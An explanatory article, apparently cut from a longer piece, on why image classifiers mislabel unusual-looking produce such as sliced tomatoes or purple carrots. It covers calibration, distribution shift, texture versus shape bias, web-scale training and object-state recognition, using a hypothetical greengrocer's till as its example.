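# How image classifiers fail on unusual-looking objects, and how user corrections reduce the errors

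## What is an atypical input to an image classifier?

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns an image one label from a set, such as "tomato", "carrot" or "squash". It learns what a tomato looks like from photographs that people have labelled or captioned, mostly of ordinary specimens. Developers adjust the model until its output agrees with those labels or captions. An atypical input is an image that fits one of the model's labels but looks like few of the training images for that label. For example, a photograph of a sliced tomato is atypical for a model trained on photographs of whole tomatoes.

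In a hypothetical greengrocer's shop, a camera sits above the scale. When a customer puts down loose fruit or vegetables, the classifier picks one of 40 labels and the till charges the price for that label. The training photographs came from a supplier's catalogue and a few weeks in the shop, and nearly all of them show whole, clean produce in the usual colours. Most weighings go well, but occasionally a customer puts down something that few of the training photographs resemble, such as a yellow tomato or half a melon.

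### From pixels to a label

A photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, it is a list of 150,528 numbers. No single number stands for "round" or "has a stalk". The layers of the network turn this list into a much shorter one, the feature vector, which often has a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Training adjusts the layers so that photographs of the same class tend to have similar feature vectors.

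For each class, the last layer holds a set of weights, one per feature. It multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the products, and the sum is the score of that class (the technical word is logit). Scores can have any size, negative ones included, so a function with the name softmax converts them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Here zₖ is the score of class k, and the sum has one term for each class. Suppose the shop sold only tomatoes, red peppers and apples, and a photograph of a whole tomato got the scores 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. The label is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence. The 84% may not be reliable. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual test,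 which is that about 80 of 100 answers with a confidence of 80% should be right. A model that passes this test at every level of confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, which matters for any unusual object placed on the scale. Scores of −6, −8 and −9, for example, also give 84%, 11% and 4%. Confidence therefore reflects how far the winning class is ahead of the other classes on the list, not how well the photograph fits the winning class.

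The error rate is the share of images in a particular set that get a wrong label, so 30 wrong labels in 1,000 images is an error rate of 3%. A group within the set, such as all the images of cut produce, has its own error rate, which may be very different from the overall rate.

In human-in-the-loop correction, a person checks the classifier's label and replaces it if it is wrong. For example, a customer sees "red pepper" on the display and taps "tomato". This correction fixes the price of that one purchase, and the shop can also keep it as data for changing the model.

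### Supervised classifiers, image-text models and multimodal language models

Developers train a supervised classifier on images labelled with a fixed list of classes. The last layer has one set of weights for each class, so a classifier for 40 products has 40 sets. Adding a 41st product requires a new set of weights and, normally, photographs of that product to fit them to.

An image-text model computes its scores from written descriptions instead. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced one such model, CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors of the same length. Training on batches of images with their accompanying texts raised the similarity between each image and its own text, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and lowered it for all the mismatched pairs. To use such a model, the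 shop writes a description of each of its 40 products, such as "a photo of a tomato". The text encoder turns each description into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the photograph. Each product's score is the similarity between its description and the photograph, divided by a number set during training (the temperature), and softmax turns the 40 scores into probabilities. The description vectors serve as the weights that a supervised classifier would have learned from labelled photographs, so the shop can add a 41st product by writing one more description.

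The wording of that line matters because a bare class name can be ambiguous. "Crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine, and a shop that sells dates would do better to write "a photo of a date, a type of fruit". *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) describes the common practice of writing several descriptions for each class and averaging their vectors.

A multimodal language model takes an image and a written request and answers in free text, which has to be converted into one of the 40 labels before the till can charge for the item. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods in use. In the open-world set-up, the model gets no list, and a text encoder matches its answer to the nearest class name. In the closed-world set-up, the request contains the whole list and tells the model to choose from it,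 but the model may still give an answer that isn't listed. If the list has "courgette" and the model answers "zucchini", comparing the two strings records an error even though the model recognised the vegetable. Kisel and colleagues therefore match such answers to the nearest name on the list as well. In the multiple-choice set-up, the model gets a handful of options, exactly one of which is right. Someone has to know the right answer to write those options, so this set-up works for testing a model but not for identifying items at a scale.

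Multimodal language models that answer in free text also don't give the list of class probabilities that supervised and image-text models produce, so a shop that wants a confidence score has to get it another way.

### Sliced tomatoes, autumn squash and a fruit with no label

A distribution shift is a difference between the images in a model's training or test set and the images it receives in use. Write x for an image and y for its true class. The probability that a given pair turns up on a greengrocer's scale is p(x, y), which can be factored in two ways. The first is p(x) · p(y|x), the probability of the image times the probability that it shows class y. The second is p(y) · p(x|y), the probability of the class times the probability that a member of it looks like this. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which factor changes. Its subject is text,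 but the same categories apply to the greengrocer's images.

Suppose the shop starts selling sliced tomatoes in trays. Photographs of tomato slices, once very rare, now turn up every day, so p(x) has changed, but p(y|x) has not, because a tray of tomato slices is still tomato. This is covariate shift, and here it consists of atypical inputs, which show a known class in a rare appearance. Atypical inputs can also occur without a shift. If one training photograph in 1,000 showed a sliced tomato and one weighing in 1,000 does so now, the distribution is the same and slices are still rare. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Beyond Confidence* when they separate "atypical" from "out-of-distribution", since a group can lie inside the training distribution and still have few examples there.

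In October the shop sells far more squash. Each squash looks like the squashes in the training set, and only the mix of classes, p(y), has changed, which is usually called label shift. This can change the error rate even when no photograph is unusual. If the classifier mislabels 10% of squash and 2% of everything else, the overall error rate is 2.4% when squash makes up 5% of weighings and 4% when it makes up 25%. The mix also changes the best guess about a doubtful image. If a photograph fits a squash and a melon equally well, the chance that it shows a squash is one in ten when the shop weighs nine melons for every squash, and three in four when it weighs three squashes for every melon.

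Then the shop starts selling pomelos, which are not on the list of labels. Softmax divides 100% among the 40 listed labels, none of which is correct, so the model classifies the pomelo as a grapefruit, possibly with high confidence. A multimodal language model may well write "pomelo", but the matching step would then change it to "grapefruit". Researchers study this problem as out-of-distribution detection. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) divides it into near and far cases, according to how much the new class resembles the old ones, and describes near cases as generally harder to detect. A pomelo would therefore usually be harder to detect than a bunch of keys left on the scale.

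Only the sliced tomato is an atypical input in the strict sense. The tomato error can be fixed by adding photographs of slices to the tomato class, the squash error by updating the estimate of what the shop sells, and the pomelo error by adding a pomelo label.

Papers define "semantic shift" in different ways. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses it to mean the appearance of new classes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling* defines it as a change in p(y) and then connects it with unseen classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses it to cover both label shift, which it illustrates by adding a class, and concept shift, in which the correct label for the same image changes. Concept shift would occur if the shop began pricing cherry tomatoes separately, because a photograph of them that was correctly labeled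 "tomato" the day before would now need a different label.

### Typicality as a matter of degree

There is no natural threshold for how rare an appearance must be before an image counts as atypical, because typicality is a matter of degree. In the psychology chapter *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch argued that most categories have no clear-cut boundaries and that people can manage them by relying on their clear cases. It sounds right to call a penguin "technically" a bird, but wrong to say this of a robin. People agree closely on how good an example something is, even when they dispute where the category ends. Rosch called the clearest cases prototypes, but warned against imagining a prototype as one particular member or a mental picture, since the evidence shows only that people judge some examples to be better than others.

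Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, linked how typical a member of a category is to the attributes it shares with others. A typical member has much in common with the rest of its category and little with neighbouring categories, but no attribute needs to be shared by every member. The tomato, for example, ranks 19th of 20 fruits and 12th of 20 vegetables in the paper's lists, which run from the best example to the worst. The same reasoning applies to pictures of one kind of fruit. A whole tomato and a thin slice of tomato hardly look alike, but a halved tomato has the skin of the whole fruit and the seed chambers of the slice.

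Machine learning measures typicality with a probability, where psychologists used ratings. *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification* (Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman, 2016) ties typicality to p(x|y), the likelihood of an image given its class. If each training photograph of a tomato is a point in the space of feature vectors, the round red tomatoes cluster near the centre. Yellow, ridged and halved ones lie further out, where the points gradually become sparser, and no clear boundary separates typical images from atypical ones.

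An image far from the centre of its class is not necessarily close to another class. A small, squat red pepper may sit on the border between pepper and tomato, while a tomato slice half hidden by a price sticker may sit in an empty region. Saleh and colleagues stress that atypical images and boundary images are not the same set, since an image can differ from typical members of its class in many ways, and only some of these make it more like a neighbouring class.

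Whether an image counts as atypical also depends on which class is used in p(x|y). Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the class that fits the image best, which has the advantage of not requiring the true class. By their measure, a tomato that looks exactly like an apple is typical because it is typical of apples, though it is very atypical under this section's definition, rarity within the image's own class. They also distinguish rare images from rare classes. If the training set contains only a dozen quinces, for example, an ordinary quince is a typical member of a rare class.

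### Rare for the model, ordinary for the grower

Whether a photograph is atypical depends on the training images, because they determine how likely an appearance is. If three of the shop's 500 carrot photographs show purple carrots, a photograph of a purple carrot is an atypical input. A farmer who grows purple varieties would find the carrot ordinary, and the same photograph would become a typical input if the developer retrained the model on the farmer's photographs. Human judgements also depend on the situation. In an example of Rosch's, a man choosing among the chairs in a furniture store will not think of them simply as chairs. Similarly, a grower looking over a crop presumably thinks of the carrots by variety, while a customer thinks of them just as carrots.

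An image can also be typical for the classifier but unusual in the shop. A carrot on a pure white background, without soil, bag or shadow, is highly typical for a model trained on catalogue images, but carrots on the shop's scale don't look like that. Staff therefore cannot tell by eye which items are atypical for their classifier. They would have to check how many similar photographs the training set contains, which is possible if the shop commissioned the model but usually impossible if it rents a multimodal language model from a company that keeps its training data private. The grower who puts a purple carrot on the scale and reads "beetroot" on the display has no reason to think that the carrot was hard to classify.

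## Why do classifiers fail on unusual images, and does more training data help?

Developers train a classifier by lowering its average loss, a number that rises as the model's answers get worse. Each training photograph normally counts equally, so rare kinds of photograph have little influence on the finished model. This is the most general reason the shop's classifier mistakes a purple carrot for a beetroot. Adding photographs of purple carrots to the training data helps a great deal, but adding another million of orange ones probably doesn't help much.

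### Three purple carrots in 500

The usual loss for one photograph is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the right class. A probability of 95% gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 10% gives about 2.3. Of the shop's 500 carrot photographs, 497 show orange carrots and three show purple ones. Suppose that partway through training, the model gives "carrot" a probability of 95% for each orange carrot and 10% for each purple one. Suppose also that a small change to its weights would raise the probability to 97% for orange carrots and lower it to 1% for purple ones. The loss would fall by 0.021 on each orange photograph, or 10.4 in total, and rise by 2.3 on each purple one, or 6.9 in total. The overall loss would fall, so training moves the weights that way and the model gets worse at purple carrots. If ten of the 500 carrots were purple, the same change would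 lower the total loss on orange photographs by 10.2 but raise it on purple ones by 23, so training would move the weights the other way.

Rare images do have some influence on training. Before the change, the purple carrots are 0.6% of the photographs but account for about a fifth of the carrot loss, because the model is so wrong about them. A large network may also be able to fit both colours without a trade-off. But it can fit three photographs using anything they have in common, such as the crumpled paper bag in the background, and then it has learned nothing that helps with a fourth purple carrot.

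Saleh and colleagues point out that in this kind of training, an ordinary image hardly affects the loss once the model classifies it correctly. Training therefore concentrates on what separates the classes, and much less on what the members of a class have in common.

### Shortcuts

The loss depends only on the probability of the right label, not on which feature of the photograph produced that probability. Suppose the staff photographed all their beetroot on one morning, on a steel tray that they used for nothing else. In the training set the tray predicts "beetroot" perfectly, so training strengthens the model's response to the tray as well as to the shape of the root. A shortcut is a feature, like this tray, that predicts the label in training but is not what makes the object a member of its class. Colour can also be a shortcut, as orange is for carrots. Test photographs from the same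 morning would not reveal the model's reliance on the tray, because they would show the tray too.

A classifier can often recognize an ordinary specimen even when some of the usual cues are missing. A whole beetroot on the scale has no tray under it, but it still has its usual shape, skin and stalks, and any of these may be enough to identify it. An unusual specimen has already lost some of its usual features, so it matters much more which of the remaining ones the model relies on.

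The best-studied case concerns texture, the repeated pattern of a surface, such as fur or elephant skin. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) examined convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs whose standard training set has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. One of them, the widely used ResNet-50, had the right class among its five most probable for 92.9% of ImageNet's validation images. A modified ResNet-50 whose features each depended on a patch of at most 9 by 9 pixels still reached 70.0%. A patch that small can show fur but hardly the outline of a dog. Fur is a fair sign of a dog, so it's debatable whether to call it a shortcut, but training on these labels evidently did little to make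 the network learn the outline as well.

### Texture or shape?

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether models rely on shape or texture by making images in which the two indicated different objects. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all of which four CNNs had classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 mixtures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks assigned each mixture to one of 16 categories. People saw each image for only 300 milliseconds, which limits how much the brain can reprocess it and so makes the comparison with a CNN fairer.

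When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude the many answers, from both people and networks, that matched neither.

The same team then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images based 81% of its decisions on shape, compared with 22% for one trained on the ordinary images. It also classified distorted images more accurately for every kind of distortion tested except blur. Both networks had the same architecture, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the training images.

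Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that the networks prefer texture and raise three objections to the method. The "texture" in the mixtures also included colour and bits of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so the networks had more texture than shape to work with. The people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

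In their own experiment, they removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 images from each of 16 categories. To destroy an image's overall shape, they cut it into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. Using a 6 by 6 grid also destroyed the shape of its parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table shows the remaining accuracy as a share of the accuracy on the original images.

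| | Overall shape destroyed | Shape of parts destroyed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

On this evidence, the older kind of network relies mainly on the shapes of parts. Better training greatly reduces that reliance without changing the architecture, though some other modern CNNs in the test kept it. The results for CLIP, the image-text model, are very close to people's. The method has weaknesses, most of which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Shuffling squares creates edges that no real object has, the smoothing filter leaves some texture behind, and some modern training recipes include image alterations that resemble the shuffling. Burgert and colleagues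 also chose most of the images because a ResNet-50 had classified them with the highest confidence, so the table shows what models need to recognise very typical images and may not hold for odd ones.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also re-examined the original test and found more problems. People often disagreed about what the textures in the mixtures were. The score is also a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate images. It uses ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For each image, it measures how high the model ranks the right label among all its labels. A ResNet-50 with basic training had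 a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. Among 32 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to use both cues better.

The general claim that CNNs rely on texture therefore looks doubtful. There is much stronger evidence that training images determine which cues a model uses. Burgert and colleagues also found this, as their networks for medical images relied more on colour and their networks for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. This makes it hard to predict which items a given classifier will get wrong. A model that relies on the shapes of parts should have trouble with cut produce, and one that relies on surface texture should have trouble with peeled produce, but the shop can't tell which kind it has from the accuracy on whole produce.

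### High confidence far from the training images

Some unusual images get uncertain answers. The squat red pepper, which lies on the border with "tomato", gets perhaps 50% for each label. Other unusual images can get confident wrong answers, because a classifier divides the whole space of feature vectors among its 40 labels, including regions where it has no training images. A slice of tomato may fall deep inside another label's region because training set the boundary using images of whole fruit.

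Nothing in the way a network computes its scores lowers its confidence on images far from the training set. In the first section, scores of 4, 2 and 1 gave "tomato" a confidence of 84%. A feature vector that points in the same direction but is twice as long gives scores of 8, 4 and 2, which raise the confidence to about 98%. A photograph with the longer vector may resemble nothing in the training set and still get the higher confidence, although unusual photographs don't always have long feature vectors.

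Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version of this for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When an input is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, it eventually stays in one region, where every score changes at a constant rate as α grows. For almost any input, one class then pulls further and further ahead of the others, and softmax confidence in it approaches 100%, unless two classes have exactly the same linear function in that region, which is very unlikely. Dividing all the scores by a fixed number, a common way to make a network less confident, only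 means that confidence approaches 100% at larger values of α.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded. It is a reason to distrust a classifier's confidence, but it can't be used to predict how often a shop's classifier will confidently mislabel a sliced tomato. They also show that some classifiers avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, every score is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training examples, so an input far from all of them gets nearly the same probability for every class.

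Saleh and colleagues show several real photographs of strange-looking objects that people named correctly but a CNN misclassified with 100% confidence.

### Strange cars and chairs in 2016

Those pictures come from a ten-year-old experiment that measured how much worse CNNs did on atypical images. Its networks are now obsolete. Saleh and colleagues tested five networks already trained on ImageNet on photographs of objects that people had confirmed to be abnormal, from a collection covering aeroplanes, boats, cars, chairs, motorbikes and sofas. Classifiers usually do worse on any new collection, because its photographs come from other sources and differ in framing, lighting and much else. A high error rate on the abnormal objects alone would therefore have been hard to interpret, so the team added a control set of typical-looking images that were new to the networks.

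The table shows the top-1 error rates, which are based only on each network's most probable class.

| Network | ImageNet validation images | New typical images | Atypical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 38.1% | 49.5% | 74.96% |
| OverFeat | 35.1% | 45.36% | 75.62% |
| Caffe | 39.4% | 51.88% | 77.12% |
| VGG-16 | 30.9% | 44.04% | 77.82% |
| VGG-19 | 30.5% | 43.72% | 76.35% |

AlexNet's error rate rose by 11 percentage points on the control set of new typical images, and by another 25 points on atypical images. For VGG-19, the increases were 13 and 33 points. The change of collection therefore explains less than a third of the total increase for each network, so the networks did not fail merely because the images were new.

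The atypical photographs may also have differed from the control set in background or viewpoint, which could explain some of the errors. The objects were chosen for their abnormality, so they were much stranger than most of what a greengrocer sells. Half a melon is far less odd, so we shouldn't expect a 75% error rate on it.

VGG-19 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on ordinary images but slightly more on atypical ones (last column). At least among these five networks, progress on the standard benchmark did not reduce errors on atypical images.

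#### Weighting the training images

If rare appearances count for too little in the average loss, an obvious remedy is to give them more weight. In the carrot example, if each purple carrot counted twice, the harmful change would add 13.8 to the loss instead of 6.9. That is more than the 10.4 it would remove, so training would no longer make the change. Saleh and colleagues tried weighting images on AlexNet. They scored each training image for typicality with a separate model that estimates how densely the training images cluster around it, then multiplied the image's loss by a weight that depended on the score. They wanted to know whether to give more weight to typical images, atypical images, or both at the expense of those in between.

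The networks in this experiment chose among only six categories, after further training on 16,153 ImageNet images, so the figures are much better than those in the table. With all training images weighted equally, AlexNet classified 65.2% of the atypical test images correctly. Giving extra weight to typical training images raised this to 68.6%, and giving it to atypical ones raised it to 70.7%. The best result, 71.5%, came from a formula that favoured both the most typical and the most atypical images, while accuracy on typical test images stayed at about 83.5%. In a second run with 4,950 images from PASCAL, a collection in which objects tend to look more typical, the same formula raised accuracy from 48.4% to 56.4% on atypical images and from 64.2% to 72.4% on typical ones.

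These gains are real but modest. Random weights, which should have no effect, reached 66.5% in the first run. The 71.5% came from the best of thirteen formulas compared on the same test images, so part of its lead over the rest is probably luck. With that formula, the network still misclassified 28% of the atypical images and 17% of the typical ones. Weighting only changes how much each of the shop's existing photographs counts in training, so it can do little for purple carrots, of which the shop has three photographs, and nothing for sliced tomatoes, of which it has none.

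### Does training on the web cure the problem?

Saleh and colleagues thought that ImageNet was large enough to even out most biases in its images. CLIP and its open copies later learned from about 400 million captioned images, hundreds of times as many, which surely include sliced tomatoes and purple carrots. These models also did far better than ImageNet classifiers on images that don't look like ordinary photographs, such as pencil sketches. This may be because such varied training data gives a model features that also work on unfamiliar images, or because the web is full of sketches, so the training data already included similar images.

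In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions from the web, and measured the similarity of two images by comparing their CLIP feature vectors. Similarity to the training set mattered. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet classes, a CLIP model correctly classified about 35% of the drawings with no close counterpart in its training set and up to 69% of those with a near copy there.

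Then, for each test drawing, they deleted every web image that was more similar to it than the nearest ImageNet photograph was, and trained the model again. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. Accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, whereas a classifier trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%. Near copies could therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

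A year later, several of the same researchers found a gap in that argument, because deleting the drawings closest to the test set had left many others in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labelled thousands of web images by hand as natural photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They found at least 11 million renditions in a version of the training set from which the earlier study had removed the near matches to six test sets.

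So they built a training set of 57 million images, as free of renditions as they could make it, and trained CLIP on it from scratch. They trained a second CLIP model on 57 million images drawn at random from the web collection. The two models scored about the same on ordinary photographs, with 39.7% for the first and 37.0% for the second. On renditions, the first model scored 17.8% and the second scored 39.6%. When the team replaced 13 million photographs in the first set with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8% and accuracy on photographs hardly changed.

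More photographs did not close the gap either. The team repeated the comparison at several sizes from 4 million to 57 million images, and each time the photographs-only model was roughly 0.4 times as accurate as its counterpart on most of the rendition tests. Adding photographs helped a little, since the model then needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy, but adding renditions was far more efficient. This fits with a result from the earlier study, in which a model trained only on the half of the web collection that most resembled six standard test sets did about as well on those tests as a model trained on the whole collection.

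The 2024 experiment is the better guide to what web-scale data does, because it removed the whole category, while the 2023 experiment removed only the closest matches. Both results can still be true, because a model trained on photographs of dogs and many sketches of other things may recognise a sketch of a dog, even if a model trained on no sketches cannot. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 and left it open. If something similar holds for produce, training on photographs of sliced cucumbers and sliced apples would help a classifier somewhat in recognising sliced tomatoes.

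That is a guess, because both experiments vary the style of the picture, and a drawing of a whole tomato is unusual in a different way from a photograph of a sliced one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their finding to carry over to other kinds of images, but they tested only renditions. Even so, it is fairly safe to advise the shop to check whether the additional images show the things the classifier gets wrong before it pays for a larger training set.

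### LAION-C: stickers, mosaics and glitches

The web contains almost every common kind of image, so testing models on unfamiliar images requires images that the web lacks. The older benchmark ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and similar damage to ImageNet photographs, but many web images are already blurred or noisy. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions so artificial that they are unlikely to appear in models' training data.

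They applied each distortion at five levels of intensity, from nearly harmless to a level at which either people or a fairly recent model could only guess. The team merged 285 classes from ImageNet's validation set into 16 broad ones, such as "bird", "chair", "tool" and "fruit", and chose 273 photographs for each. Applying six distortions at five intensities produced just over 130,000 images. They tested 58 vision models, from small, old ones to large ones trained on web-scale data, and gave a subset of the images to two multimodal language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen students also classified distorted images in a darkened laboratory, completing 11,400 trials. They had up to 2.5 seconds to look at each image and were offered a cash bonus for good results.

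The team also trained one large model further on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions, to check that the distorted images still held enough information to recognise the objects. The table gives the model's accuracy before and after this training, and compares the best model with the best person.

| Distortion | What it does | Before extra training | After | Best model against best person |
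|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% | About equal |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as bent vertical line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% | About equal; people ahead at the highest intensity |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the image and its colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% | About equal |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model well ahead |
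| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping circles, stars and squares | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model well ahead |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over it | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model well ahead |

The same model was right on 99.8% of undistorted photographs before the extra training, so the distortions lowered its accuracy a great deal, stickers most of all. Even so, the best models now match or beat the best people on this benchmark, whereas people were far ahead in studies a few years earlier. This is the strongest evidence for web-scale training, because here the models can't have benefited from a large supply of similar images. However, the comparison takes the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people separately for each distortion, which favours the models. That would hardly explain the wide margins on the last three distortions, but it makes the near ties on the first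 three harder to interpret.

The models don't classify images the way people do. Li and colleagues measured how much the errors of models and people overlapped, with 1 meaning exactly the same errors and 0 meaning no more overlap than chance. The values ranged from 0 to about 0.4. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use many cues, very likely including the background. The background can help a lot in web photographs, where fruit often sits in a bowl or hangs on a tree, but not on the shop's scale, where it is the same for every item.

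The benchmark was difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Li and colleagues, but both models date from 2024 and their makers have replaced them several times since. The newer test by Kim and colleagues includes two families of models with large-scale training, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Both relied more on shape than on texture, and within each family the more accurate models made better use of both cues. Neither family consists of multimodal language models like those a shop might rent in 2026.

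A more basic difficulty is that LAION-C consists of damaged pictures of ordinary objects. When stickers cover part of a photograph, a model succeeds if it can recover a familiar appearance from what still shows. A picture of a sliced tomato may be perfectly sharp, but slicing removes most of the skin from view and exposes seed chambers that no photograph of a whole tomato shows. A model could be superb at filling in what a sticker hides and still have no link between that cut surface and the word "tomato". It could also fail to recognise a yellow tomato, where nothing is hidden. The glitched images do contain false colours, but in shifted strips across the whole picture, which hardly resemble the colouring of an unusual variety.

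LAION-C's 16 broad classes also make its task easier than the shop's. A model that mistakes a lemon for an orange is still marked correct, because both are fruit, but at the till the same mistake means the customer pays the wrong price.

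## Why are cut, peeled and cooked items misrecognised?

Slicing a tomato changes its object state, a condition such as whole, peeled, sliced or cooked that alters an object's look but not its identity. The shop still charges for it as a tomato. Some errors on such items happen because the training set has too few photographs of sliced tomatoes, and adding more would fix them. Others happen because cutting or cooking has removed the features that distinguished one product from another, so further training doesn't help.

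### What cutting, peeling and cooking remove

Cutting hinders recognition the most because it breaks up the object's outline and exposes its inside. Suppose a cook cuts an unpeeled potato, roughly a 6 cm cube, into 1 cm dice. The whole potato had 216 square centimetres of skin. The 216 dice have 1,296 square centimetres of surface in total, so only a sixth of it is skin and the rest is pale flesh.

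The pieces are also small. If the camera's view is 20 cm wide and the image is 224 pixels across, a whole carrot lying across the scale spans most of the image, but a 1 cm cube is about 11 pixels wide and a 3 mm strip is about three. Fine detail in the flesh may disappear at that size.

Finally, cutting can turn one object into many pieces. *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (2025) gives two reasons why software that follows an object through a video, such as SAM2, often loses an object that changes state. The software works on the assumption that the object stays in one connected piece, and the object's earlier appearance stops being a reliable guide.

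Cut food can look like a different food and be easily confused with it. *Progressive Reasoning with Primitive Correction for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a multimodal language model described diced cheese as "sliced potato". *A Dataset and Framework for Learning State-invariant Object Representations* (Sarkar and Kak, 2024) shows similar-looking photographs of a chopped tomato and an apple, and *Chop & Learn* (Saini, Wang and colleagues, 2023) names apple and potato as similar when cut into thin strips (julienne). Only the cheese example is a recorded error, and it is a single image. Researchers chose the other two pairs for their similarity and did not count how often a model confuses them.

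Peeling keeps an object's outline and size but removes the colour and texture of its skin. To give another hypothetical example, a peeled potato might be mistaken for a peeled turnip. The nearest thing to a measurement of this effect is in *Exploring Object Status Recognition for Recipe Progress Tracking in Non-Visual Cooking* (2025), which tested a system that matches frames of cooking videos to recipe steps. With CLIP, the system got 68% of the steps right on average but only 20% in a video about kimchi made from watermelon rind. The study attributes the low score to the rind being white, whereas most photographs of watermelons show green skin. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one video, and the score measures how often the system identified the recipe step, not the ingredient.

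Cooking changes colour and surface, and often shape as well. *Modeling Colors of Single Attribute Variations with Application to Food Appearance* (2015) describes how heat turns an even colour into many shades of brown. Hypothetically, roasted red pepper could look like roasted tomato, and a cooked, peeled beetroot like a dark plum. The study of cooking videos also reports trouble with a soup whose ingredients had merged into an even mass. The method's accuracy was 54.2% on that video and 62.2% on average, a difference well within the ordinary variation between videos.

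### Can models tell that an item is cut?

A model that could recognise that an object had been sliced might be able to compensate for the missing outline. Early work tested only whether models could recognise such states. In *Identifying Object States in Cooking-Related Images*, Jelodar, Salekin and Sun (2018) collected 9,309 photographs of 17 common ingredients and sorted them into 11 classes, including whole, peeled, sliced, diced, grated and juice. They divided states into changes of shape and changes of surface. A ResNet pretrained on ImageNet identified the correct state in 80.4% of the test images, and many of its mistakes were on images that were ambiguous or showed several states.

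Training a separate network for each ingredient then raised the average to about 87%. Part of that gain came simply from giving each network fewer states to choose from, since butter, for example, is never peeled. Knowing the ingredient probably also helps a network tell the remaining states apart, because a sliced egg and a sliced carrot look so different.

Two smaller experiments of the same year had similar results. *Classifying cooking object's state using a tuned VGG convolutional neural network* (2018) reported 77% accuracy on seven states. *Cooking State Recognition from Images Using Inception Architecture* (2018) reported 76% accuracy for juice but only 59% for julienne. Neither experiment tested whether the network could identify the vegetable, so the figures can't be read as error rates for a till.

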